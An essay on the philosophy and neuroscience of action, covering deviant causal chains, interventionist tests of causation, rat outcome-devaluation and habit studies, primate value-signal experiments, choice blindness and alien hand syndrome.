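Di Nucci, who treats ordinary breathing as something that merely happens, has suggested that we don't guide our breathing because we can't hold our breath forever. But we can't hold an arm in the air forever either, and raising an arm is an action. *Agentially Controlled Action* adds that a determined person could probably suppress swallowing or consciously control their posture indefinitely. Being able to suppress swallowing doesn't make every unnoticed swallow an action.

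The article concludes that an agent must have some causal influence on a movement while it is happening. The coasting driver does this by attending to the road and repeatedly deciding not to brake. If she closed her eyes, or became absorbed in remembering an argument at work, she would no longer be in control and would no longer be acting.

Closing her eyes clearly makes a difference, because the driver would then not notice if the car drifted. It is less clear that a wandering mind does, because people often drive a familiar road while thinking about something else, and we would normally say that they are driving. Driving seems to require that something in the driver is actually monitoring the car's course and would correct it in light of where she wants to go. This monitoring is a causal process, even when it leads to no correction. The requirement also helps distinguish driving from breathing,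 because the brainstem monitors oxygen and carbon dioxide without reference to what the person intends. But the distinction is imperfect, because a person who is about to run out of breath will feel it, which means that some of the monitoring of ordinary breathing reaches the person.

### Peacocke's scientist

A movement can be perfectly sensitive to an intention and still seem not to be the agent's action. In Christopher Peacocke's 1979 example, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates the nerves to her muscles so that she moves as she intended. However many fingers she intends to raise, that many go up. But Peacocke denies that raising them is her action, because an agent must be the originator of what she does.

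He therefore adds a condition that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this condition is arbitrary, and discusses a case from John Bishop that makes it look too strict. An assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves, so that signals from her brain can reach her arm. The assistant does this intentionally, so the chain runs through his intention. But he is only doing what a piece of nerve would do, and when the patient raises her arm, the action seems to be hers.

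Bishop thinks the difference lies in feedback. When you reach for a cup, information about your arm's position returns to your brain, which uses it to adjust the reach. The assistant doesn't interfere with this process. The scientist does, because the information needed to adjust the patient's movement goes to the scientist instead of the patient. Bishop requires that if a feedback signal returns to anyone's central mental processes, it returns to the agent's.

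But if the scientist can relay signals in one direction, they could presumably also relay feedback to the patient's brain. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that Bishop's condition would then no longer separate the scientist from the assistant. The article also describes a patient who tries to control her movements by watching mirrors and fake images. The images might mislead her while her arm still happens to move as she intends. Her intention would cause the movement and the feedback would go to her brain, but the movement would match her intention only by accident. Bishop could require the feedback to originate in the movement, but he would then have to say how a movement must cause information about itself, and that causal relation can be deviant too.

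One could also reply that the patient does raise her own finger. This reply becomes more attractive the less the scientist does. If a machine read the intention and stimulated the nerves, most people would probably regard it as a prosthesis. It would be odd if replacing the machine with a person who does exactly the same thing made the movement someone else's.

The relevant difference may be who selects the movement. The assistant can drop the wires, but he can't make the patient raise two fingers when she intended to raise one. The scientist can. If the scientist considers each time whether to comply, she compares the options and settles which movement will occur, and the patient's intention functions more like a request. If the scientist has instead trained herself to relay every signal without considering it, she does little more than the machine, and I am inclined to say that the patient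 acts. Whether the patient acts then depends on what goes on inside the scientist, which Peacocke's description leaves open.

### What "causes" means

All these cases involve judgments about what caused what. We can test such a judgment by intervening, which means changing one state directly while leaving the others alone and seeing what else changes. To test whether the ledge agent's value for the fruit causes its step, we could replace the +10 with −200, leaving the fruit and the cliff as they are. If the agent's values control its legs, it will now step left off the cliff, since it values the fall at only −100. If its values are disconnected from its legs, it will still go right.

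When we "leave the others alone," we must still let the change spread along whatever route it would normally take. If we also froze the signal from the comparison to the legs, no change in the values could affect how the legs move.

The nervous climber passes this test. Without his desire to be rid of the other man, he wouldn't become nervous and would keep his grip. The test correctly shows that his desire caused the slip, but not that he acted on it. To find out what is missing, we have to change the details of his intention. These details don't affect how the rope slips.

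A connection that helps cause one movement may not help cause another, so we also need to ask what caused each particular movement. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) examines this in simulated agents that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The agents evolved over 30,000 generations, and each has a brain of at most eight nodes, which are either on or off. The researchers used a counterfactual analysis to find which nodes' states caused each movement, and a node could be a cause by being off. In one agent, a sensor connected directly to both motors was not among the causes of a movement to the right, but later in the same trial it helped cause what the motors did.

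Juel and colleagues then compared agents that had evolved with one sensor to agents that had evolved with two. The one-sensor agents had to rely more on memory to tell the blocks apart, and internal nodes made up a larger share of the direct causes of their movements. This doesn't show that evaluations caused the movements, since an internal node might only store where a block was a moment ago.

### Backup causes

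The simple intervention test fails when something else would have produced the same action. Suppose an engineer worries that the ledge agent might step off the cliff, and installs a backup device that moves the agent's legs right whenever its own circuit doesn't. The agent then compares its values and steps right using its own circuit, so the backup does nothing.

Let $V$ be 1 if the agent's values favour right and 0 if they favour left. The agent's own circuit sends a signal $M$ to step right, the backup sends a signal $B$, and the agent steps right ($R = 1$) if either signal is on, and left otherwise:

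$$M = V, \qquad B = 1 - M, \qquad R = \max(M, B)$$

In the actual case, $V = 1$, so $M = 1$, $B = 0$ and $R = 1$. If we set $V$ to 0, then $M$ becomes 0, the backup switches on, and $R$ is still 1. The agent would have stepped right whatever its values were, but its values still caused the step, because the backup never sent a signal.

We can repair the test by holding the backup at its actual value. If we keep $B$ at 0 and set $V$ to 0, $R$ becomes 0 and the agent steps left. This is a fair test of what caused the actual step, since the backup was idle.

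The repair doesn't handle every case. Suppose a second controller always sends its own signal to go right, instead of waiting for the agent's circuit to fail. Two signals then reach the legs, and either alone would have been enough to make the agent go right.

| Case | If we make the agent prefer left | If we also hold the other device as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Values drive the legs, no other device | Steps left | Steps left |
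| Values disconnected, motor jammed | Steps right | Steps right |
| Backup stands by | Steps right | Steps left |
| Second controller also signals "right" | Steps right | Steps right |

This test can't distinguish the agent with two active signals from the agent with disconnected values. Switching off only the second controller wouldn't change the step either, so the test would imply that neither signal caused it. It is more natural to say that the two signals caused the step together, since switching off both would have changed it. Whether the agent's values were then a cause or only part of one is partly a question about how to use the word "cause".

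Backup devices also cause trouble for Frankfurt's idea of guidance. In 1969 he used one to argue that people can be responsible for something even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Someone might do a thing for their own reasons while a device stands ready to make them do it if they waver. Di Nucci argues that this counterexample is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of action. On the ledge, the agent with the backup can't change the direction of its step, because the device would prevent any change. If guidance requires that ability, the agent isn't guiding its step, even though the device never did anything.

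The same repair helps here. We should suppose the backup stays idle and ask whether the agent would then have corrected its step. If so, the agent was guiding it. If the superhero only watches because Ian's aim is good enough, Ian has the same control over the shot as he would have had without the superhero. Di Nucci is willing to say that Ian and the superhero then both have guidance and both kill Jen intentionally.

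### The guidance condition

The surviving repairs can be combined into a guidance condition. An evaluation must produce an intention that causes the movement, and the movement must depend on what the intention specifies, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. The agent must also monitor the movement and be able to correct it if it departs from the intention. When we test for any of this, we assume that backup mechanisms that were inactive in the actual case would have stayed inactive.

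The climber fails because his slip would have been the same if he had intended to let the rope out slowly, and because he couldn't stop it. The same kind of failure can occur earlier, between the evaluation and the intention. Suppose the ledge agent's overheating circuit flips the switch that settles the agent on going right, instead of warping the motor. Its evaluation has caused an intention, but a +10 for fruit on the left would have flipped the same switch. The agent has decided because of its evaluation only if the intention also depends on which option the agent ranks higher.

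Some movements seem to be actions even though they end too quickly to be corrected. A person who deliberately flicks a switch may have no time to adjust the flick once it has begun, and the ledge agent cannot correct its single step on a grid. For these cases, we could drop the demand for correction and rely on sensitivity alone, or we could apply that demand to the preparation of the movement. Neither choice follows from Frankfurt's account.

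The condition also requires that the agent do the monitoring, which is the hardest part to explain in causal terms. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler reports Frankfurt's view that the deepest challenge for a theory of action is to distinguish processes that an individual guides from those that occur without the individual's guidance. According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, Buehler suggests that control by the brain's executive system counts as the individual's control because that system flexibly coordinates the others, which the respiratory centre in the brainstem doesn't do. This gives a reason to treat ordinary breathing differently from a deliberate deep breath, but its implications are less clear when two people share control, as in Peacocke's case.

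According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson was pessimistic about finding a causal account of "the right way", while Alvin Goldman suggested the task was empirical rather than philosophical. Goldman may be right about much of how an intention moves a muscle, since physiologists can discover which signals adjust a reaching movement and where they come from. But we could know every signal that passed between Peacocke's patient and the scientist and still disagree about whether the patient or the scientist raised the finger.

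## Experiments on whether evaluations drive choices

An engineer can test whether the ledge agent's values cause its step by replacing the +10 with −200 and seeing which way the agent goes. An experimenter can change a rat's values less directly, by making the rat ill after it eats a food so that it wants that food less. Psychologists have used this method since the early 1980s to test whether rats act because of how they value the results.

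### The outcome devaluation test

The method grew out of a dispute about what animals learn from rewards. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes and concluded that they didn't understand how their actions got them out. He thought that a good result only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). If he was right, a rat presses a lever because food followed pressing in the past, much as the trained actor in the ledge example keeps stepping to the right after an engineer deletes its critic. The alternative is that the rat presses because it expects food and wants it.

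Both accounts predict that the rat will press as long as the food stays good, but they differ on what it will do if the food becomes unpleasant while it is away from the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in three steps in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
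2. The experimenters gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by making the rats ill after they ate it.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered any food.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than the control rats did. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods alternating within each session, and got the same result.

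The third step matters because a rat that earned the food again would taste it, dislike it, and learn not to press, and Thorndike could easily explain that. Experiments in Edward Tolman's laboratory had this weakness. Rats that had always found bran mash at the end of a maze ran more slowly after finding sunflower seeds there once, but they had met the worse food in the maze. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine a new dislike of the food with what they had learned earlier about the lever. The control group rules out the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general. A later test, in which the rats relearned to press, confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

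As Blaisdell describes it, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, using sugar solution and food pellets. They then paired one of the foods with illness. When both the lever and the chain were available, the rats performed the action that had earned that food less than before, but performed the other action as much as before. Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without making any rats ill, by letting them eat their fill of one food for an hour before the test.

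These experiments are good evidence that the current value of a food helps cause what a rat does to get it, but weaker evidence that the rat compares its options. Perhaps the sight of the lever reminds the rat of pellets, and its attitude to pellets then encourages or discourages pressing, without the rat considering the chain. Such a rat would respond to devaluation in the same way as a rat that compares its options.

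### A change in value that the rat has not yet discovered

Making a food unpleasant doesn't always immediately change how a rat evaluates it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. The next day, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again in the meantime. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste the solution again to learn that it now dislikes it. However, Robert Rescorla found that a single illness could reduce responding even in rats that hadn't tasted the food again.

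Balleine and colleagues suspected that the effect of devaluing a food on an action depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with the order reversed for half the rats. In one 30-minute session, the sequence earned sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection meant to devalue the solution immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, a delay that had prevented devaluation in earlier experiments. The next day, in a test without sugar solution, the first group performed the second action less than the other group, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

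The researchers attribute this to two processes. An action just before the food depends on a conditioned reaction to the food, while an earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from experience. If they are right, the same rat can have two states that could each count as its evaluation of the solution, and for a day these can favour different behaviour. The result also shows why an animal that keeps working for a devalued food may still be acting on an evaluation that is out of date. Blaisdell attributes some early failures to find a devaluation effect to such outdated evaluations.

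### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A rat might respond to a food's value without having learned that its own action produces the food. To test for this, experimenters change how much the food depends on the action. One simple measure of dependence is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no action})$$

If a rat gets a pellet in 20% of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise, $\Delta P$ is 0.2. If the experimenter also delivers pellets in 20% of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0, and the rat has no reason to press even if it likes pellets as much as ever.

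Colwill and Rescorla tested rats that pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When one of the foods also started to arrive for free, the rats reduced the action that earned it but not the other action. A general loss of appetite would presumably have reduced both.

A stricter test makes $\Delta P$ negative, so that the food arrives only if the animal doesn't act. Peter Holland sounded a tone before delivering food, but withheld the food whenever a rat approached the food dispenser during the tone. The rats learned to approach the dispenser anyway. An onlooker would probably have said they were going there to get food, although going there prevented them from getting it. The usual explanation is that the rats had learned to connect the tone with food, and that an animal tends to approach a place where it expects food, regardless of what approaching achieves.

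In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using both kinds of test to judge whether an animal acts intentionally. *Actions and Habits* (2018) sets out the resulting account, in which an action is goal-directed if a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it jointly produce the action through practical inference. Changing the value of the outcome tests for the desire. The belief criterion requires that this change affect the action because the action produces the outcome, not merely because the animal associates the outcome with the place or a sound.

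This is close to an experimental version of Davidson's conditions, in which experimenters can manipulate both the pro-attitude and the belief. Like those conditions, it doesn't require a second option, so a rat with a single lever could pass both tests without deciding anything in the functionalist's sense.

A rat's failure is also hard to interpret, because the tests never examine beliefs and desires separately. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may no longer want pellets but believe that the lever now produces something else. The man who leaves his umbrella at home presents the same difficulty. In a 1995 reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson accepted that one can't test a single belief attribution in isolation, and said they had emphasized "the pragmatic value, rather than the logical force" of their criteria.

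### Long training and habits

Even in the first devaluation experiments, the rats didn't stop pressing completely. *minor action puzzle*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson recalling that some presses seemed unaffected by the food's value, and that he and his colleagues had speculated that these were habits. A habit in this sense is a response that a situation triggers regardless of how much the animal now wants the result.

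In 1982 Adams reported that rats' pressing became insensitive to devaluation with more training. Several laboratories have replicated this, but *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes evidence that the type of training matters too. In a 1983 experiment, some rats pressed on a ratio schedule, on which each press has a certain chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produces about twice as much. Others pressed on an interval schedule, on which food becomes available after a wait and the next press collects it, so pressing faster produces little extra. The experimenters matched the chance that a press would produce food across the two groups. After devaluation, the rats from the ratio schedule pressed less, ending up at about the same rate as the rats from the interval schedule, which pressed as much as before.

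This suggests that the two processes add up, and that devaluation removes only one of them. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* gives the probability of a response as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(Ig + h - C)}}$$

where $g$ is the strength of the goal-directed process, $h$ is the strength of the habit, and $I$ is 1 if the animal still values the food and 0 if it doesn't. The constants $\tau$ and $C$ determine how steeply responding rises with total strength, and where it reaches 50%. To see what follows, take $\tau = 10$ and $C = 0.5$, with strengths chosen for illustration.

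| Training | $g$ | $h$ | Chance of pressing, food still good | Chance of pressing, food devalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.2 | 73% | 5% |
| Long | 0.1 | 0.6 | 88% | 73% |

The rat with little training and a good food presses exactly as often as the rat with long training and a bad food, but only the first presses largely because it values the food. The habit doesn't have to replace the evaluation. After long training, the value of the food still raises the chance of pressing from 73% to 88%, so both processes contribute when the rat presses for a food it likes, as both signals did when a second controller on the ledge also signaled the legs to go right.

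The model also explains why long training weakens the goal-directed process. A rat learns that pressing matters by noticing that it gets more food when it presses more. Once it presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences this contrast. On a fixed interval schedule, rats pause after each piece of food and then speed up, so they keep experiencing the contrast. One study found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after extended training on this schedule, but not on a random one.

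Other results don't fit a simple progression from goals to habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions. They still pressed less when they were allowed to drink alcohol before the test, although some individuals became more habitual and others less. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions but sensitive after sixteen, which reverses the usual order. The amount of training therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether an animal's evaluations drive its behaviour, so researchers need to test the animals directly.

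### Habits in people

Psychologists have found it hard to create habits in the laboratory by training people for longer, even though people clearly have habits in everyday life. For example, someone who has moved an armchair may still walk to the empty corner to sit down.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have induced habits in people by overtraining them. They trained people to press buttons for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. People who had trained for one day responded less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits by overtraining, including two attempts to replicate the 2009 result. Two other groups also failed to replicate it.

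*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a more recent study, trained people through a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory. Longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation, but the participants who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning, which stores action values as Q-learning does, was associated with goal-directed behaviour and not with habits. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because stored values are slow to reflect a devaluation.

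The companion test has not settled the matter. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version in which responding prevents the reward. The test's failure to detect habits could mean that the training produced none or that the test is poor at detecting them. A person acting entirely on their goals might also keep responding for a while, because they have much past evidence that responding brings the reward and little that it no longer does.

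A few days of pressing buttons may be too little to create a habit like walking to an armchair, so the failures to produce habits aren't evidence that people's evaluations drive nearly everything they do. When someone acts out of habit, their present evaluation of the result doesn't cause the action, though an earlier decision may explain it.

### Stimulating cells that track value

Devaluation changes an evaluation indirectly, through the stomach, but neuroscientists have also tried to change evaluations directly in the brain. Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. When monkeys choose between juices, some cells there respond in proportion to the value of one of the offers. Others respond to which juice the monkey chooses, and a third group responds to the value of the chosen offer. The region therefore has signals for both the input to the choice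 and its result, which would make sense if it compared the values, but these signals could also track value without affecting what the monkey does.

Suppose a monkey can have one drop of juice A or several drops of juice B. Let $q$ be the number of drops of B, $\rho$ the number at which the monkey chooses each juice half the time, and $k$ a measure of how consistently it chooses. A simple model of its choices is

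$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{q^k}{q^k + \rho^k}$$

If stimulation raised the value of A, it would raise $\rho$, because the monkey would need more of B to make up for A. If stimulation disrupted the comparison of the two values, it would lower $k$. The table below shows a monkey that starts with $\rho = 2$ and $k = 4$.

| Drops of B | Normal choice of B | A becomes more valuable ($\rho = 3$) | Comparison disrupted ($k = 1$) |
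|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 76% | 67% |

Ballesta and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current raised the value of individual offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current disrupted both the values and their comparison, so the monkeys chose more erratically. This comes closer than any devaluation experiment to replacing the +10 on the ledge, because the researchers intervened in the brain and left the juice unchanged.

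*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports a later experiment in which weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. Together, the experiments support a causal role for the region in both valuing and comparing. But weak currents changed values in one experiment and not in the other, so a current is a much less precise tool than the edit on the ledge. It can affect many cells at once, including cells with different roles.

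Switching the region off can also change choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to inactivate part of the orbital cortex while mice chose between juices. Their choices became more variable, and the relative value of the juices, as measured by those choices, changed erratically. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, researchers stimulated 56 sites in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, while two monkeys decided whether to accept an object. Stimulation made the monkeys more likely to choose the object at some sites and less likely at others. The effect was clearest for objects of medium value, as one would expect if stimulation raises or lowers an evaluation that already settles the choice when an object is very good or very bad.

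### Whether the brain computes values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not compute economic values by default, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. By "value" they mean a quantity on a common scale that a brain could use to compare juice with money or rest. They point out that animals could learn directly which action to take, as the actor on the ledge does. People can also choose by rules of thumb, such as picking the option that is better on the feature they care about most. An observer could still assign the options numbers that fit these choices, and activity in many cells might correlate with those numbers.

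On this view, shifting a choice with an electric current doesn't prove that the current changed a value. The monkey's choices might shift in the same way if the current made juice A seem sweeter or drew attention to it. Defenders of value cells can reply that some of these cells respond similarly to amounts of different juices that the monkey treats as equally good. That is hard to explain if the cells represent only sweetness, but it doesn't completely rule out that they reflect attention, because a monkey may attend more to what it values more.

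Hayden and Niv's argument threatens the causal criterion less than it may seem to, because the criterion requires an agent to represent one option as better than another, but not to put a number on either. A person who always picks the sweeter fruit, and prefers it because it is sweeter, may be evaluating fruit without using a common scale. The suggestion that animals learn actions directly is a more serious threat. If an animal makes a choice this way, no evaluation of the options causes the choice at the time. But direct learning can't easily explain all of the lever presses by Adams and Dickinson's rats. Past rewards had taught those rats to press, but they pressed less after no bad experience at the lever itself.

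### Silencing a parietal area

Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), toward the back of the brain, often looks like the running tally in the accumulation model. In the usual experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports with an eye movement whether most of them are going left or right. As it watches, many LIP cells fire more and more strongly if the monkey is about to look toward the place they represent.

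Katz and colleagues (2016) used a drug to switch off cells of this kind in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and found no measurable effect on how well the monkeys judged the motion. Switching off area MT, which responds to visual motion, severely impaired their judgments, although MT activity was much more weakly related to their choices than LIP activity was. LIP may have been receiving feedback about a decision that other regions had made, a possibility mentioned in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*.

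Later experiments make the finding look less conclusive. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, researchers inactivated LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the motion of dots and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The monkeys' decisions became biased, but the bias faded within a session and over successive sessions, while the cells were still inactive. Presumably other regions took over. An experimenter who tested too late, or tested an animal with a lot of practice, could have missed the effect.

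The brain regions that take over when the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is inactivated resemble the backup device on the ledge. To test whether LIP normally helps cause the choice, an experimenter would have to keep those regions idle. Nobody can yet do this reliably in a brain, where the backup may be the same network of cells working in a slightly different way. A change in behaviour after inactivation is therefore much more informative than no change.

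The results also depend on what the animal has to do. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* discusses an experiment by Kubanek and colleagues in which inactivating LIP biased the choices monkeys made with their eyes but not those they made with their hands. In the article's own experiment, monkeys chose freely between equally rewarding targets, and the results only partly agreed with Kubanek's. If LIP mainly affects choices made with the eyes, it may have more to do with selecting an eye movement than with evaluating its outcome.

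*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* places the threshold of the accumulation model outside LIP. When researchers inactivated part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, activity in LIP kept building for longer. The average firing rate just before the decision ended rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. This suggests that the colliculus normally helps to stop the process when LIP's activity is high enough. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* applied a similar method to earlier stages of vision. It compared, before and after silencing nearby cells, signals that predicted monkeys' choices, in order to separate signals that contribute to a decision from those that only accompany it.

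Most of these experiments concern perceptual decisions, such as whether dots are moving left. Judging that they are doesn't represent anything as better or worse. The monkey evaluates its options only in that it wants juice and looks toward the target it expects to earn it juice. The experiments show that a signal can easily track a decision without being necessary for it, but they provide little direct evidence about whether evaluations cause choices. The juice experiments bear on that question more directly.

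### Choice blindness

Researchers can ask people why they made a choice, but people don't always notice when they are asked about an option they didn't choose. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness".

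Many participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had. These features can't have been why they chose the other photograph, so people sometimes sincerely give reasons they didn't act on. Other participants mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen, which suggests that people sometimes still report their actual reasons after the swap.

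*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for photographs they had chosen with those they gave for photographs they had not, and found no significant difference on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. Perhaps people work out their reasons in much the same way in both cases, by looking at the photograph and asking themselves what is attractive about it. The reasons they give for ordinary choices could still be true. A man who chose a face for its smile may look at it again, notice the smile and correctly say that he chose it for that, though his confidence would be poor evidence that he was right.

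*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting which face they chose can't fully explain why participants miss the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that some participants detect a swap without reporting it. If so, relying on their reports overstates how blind people are to their choices, though participants still gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen.

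None of this shows that participants chose without evaluating the faces, because the swap came after the choice and couldn't affect what produced it. Choice blindness is compatible with a participant finding one face more attractive, choosing it for that reason, and then being wrong about what made it attractive. It is also compatible with the faces seeming about equal and the choice being nearly arbitrary. To find out whether a smile drove the choice, an experimenter would have to change the smile before the participant chose and see whether the choice changed.

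A mistaken reason can still affect a person's later choices. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites experiments in which people who had received false feedback about their choices changed their preferences to match. Someone who has just explained what is attractive about a face they rejected may prefer that face the next time, so the evaluation they reported may help cause their second choice even though it didn't cause their first.

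## Alien hand syndrome: what happens to patients

Some people with brain damage watch one of their own hands do something that looks deliberate, and insist that they didn't mean to do it. This is roughly the opposite of what happened in the choice blindness experiments, where people explained choices they had never made.

*Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025) reviews cases of alien hand syndrome from 1900 onward. One man was shaving with one hand when the other unzipped his jacket for no clear reason. Another patient turned the page of a book with one hand while the other closed it. Some of the movements are dangerous. One patient's hand reached for a burning napkin and had to be held back with the other hand. Another patient was driving safely with one hand when the other tried to take the steering wheel. Patients have also woken up because one of their hands was slapping or choking them.

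*Alien hand syndrome in AIDS* (Caixeta, Maciel and colleagues, 2007) describes a 41-year-old woman who couldn't get her left hand to open a door or hold an umbrella. Instead, it groped for things she didn't need, and she talked to it and fought it. *Self-restraint in a patient with alien hand syndrome following cerebral infarction* (Sugawara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 72-year-old woman who had a stroke, after which her right hand grasped objects and compulsively handled tools, and she restrained it.

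Patients can have problems besides unwanted movement. Some intend to move the hand, but it stops halfway or doesn't start. Others have trouble making up their minds. A patient in 1900 kept picking up test blocks and putting them down again, and a patient in 1944 did the same with bread she was trying to buy. A few say things they don't mean. One woman was frustrated that she kept saying the opposite of what she intended.

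The condition comes and goes, and between episodes the same hand may do whatever the patient wants. When a stroke causes it, it usually appears days or weeks later and disappears within a year. *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage*, a case report from 2026, explains that there are no reliable estimates of how common the condition is, partly because doctors use the terms inconsistently.

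### Two conditions with one name

In 1972 Brion and Jedynak described "the sign of the foreign hand" in patients with tumours of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. They used the phrase for two different things. Some patients who held one hand in the other, out of sight, didn't recognize it as their own. Another patient could see his left hand writing gibberish, and it seemed to him that someone else was writing. English-speaking neurologists translated the phrase as "alien hand", and some later applied it to arms that float upward without the patient noticing.

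In 1991 Sergio Della Sala and colleagues, who had followed over time a case affecting the right hand, proposed the term "anarchic hand" for a hand that makes purposeful movements its owner doesn't intend. Pacherie (2007) quotes Marchetti and Della Sala's later definition, which describes the movements as "clearly goal-directed and well executed but unintended". Patients say that the hand seems to have a will of its own, but they never deny that it is theirs. In this usage, "alien hand" means a hand that feels as if it doesn't belong to the patient, whether or not it moves.

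Many philosophers have adopted the distinction, but most neurologists have not. Mark found 28 articles in PubMed that use "anarchic hand" and more than 260 that use "alien hand". The older term still causes confusion. *When the diagnosis is in the patient's hand* (2024) defines alien hand syndrome partly by a feeling that the limb is no longer one's own, while Schaefer and colleagues write in *Alien Hand Syndrome* (2010) that patients know the limb is still part of their body. Two studies of "alien hand" may therefore be about quite different patients.

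### The frontal, callosal and posterior forms

In 1992 Todd Feinberg and colleagues distinguished a frontal form of alien hand syndrome from a callosal one and noted some early evidence for a third. Neurologists now usually recognize three forms.

| Form | Usual damage | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Inner surface of the frontal lobe, on the side opposite the hand | Grasps and handles nearby objects and has trouble letting go |
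| Callosal | Corpus callosum or the cortex next to it | Undoes or interferes with what the other hand is doing |
| Posterior | Parietal lobe, thalamus, or other areas toward the back of the brain | Floats upward or reaches clumsily, with poor feeling in the limb |

The frontal form usually affects the dominant hand, which can grip an object so tightly that even an examiner struggles to free it. The callosal form usually affects the left hand of right-handed people. In 1986, Levine and Rinn described a patient who had the posterior form after a stroke. One of her hands pinched her other arm and knocked off her glasses, more often when she was upset.

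A patient can have more than one form of the syndrome. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* (Qu, Gan et al., 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged both the frontal lobe and the corpus callosum. Her right hand grasped things involuntarily, as in the frontal form, while her left hand worked against her right, as in the callosal form.

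The posterior form may not belong with the other two. Onofrj and Thomas (2015) studied 19 patients with corticobasal syndrome, a rare degenerative disease of the cortex and the structures beneath it. Four of them made floating or writhing movements during a brain scan. The researchers argue that such movements should not be classified as alien hand. An arm's upward drift doesn't seem purposeful, so it raises different questions from a hand undoing a button.

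For this reason some researchers now sort cases by behaviour instead of by the site of the damage. Mark, Pacella and colleagues (2025) separate purposeful movements from floating and self-grabbing, and both of these from conflicts between the hands. They list separately failures to obey commands and the patient's sense that the hand is a person or that something outside the body is guiding it. In *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, Lewis-Smith and colleagues (2020) drew up 13 questions for patients on similar topics. If researchers used such lists routinely, they could at least tell whether two reports described the same thing.

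### Utilization behaviour

The neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects were in front of them, correctly but at the wrong time. When he put a pair of glasses in front of one patient, the patient put them on. Lhermitte then put down a second pair and a third, and the patient wore all three at once. He told another patient, who was visiting an apartment, that it was a museum. The patient began commenting on the pictures, noticed a hammer and some nails, and hung a painting that had been standing on the floor.

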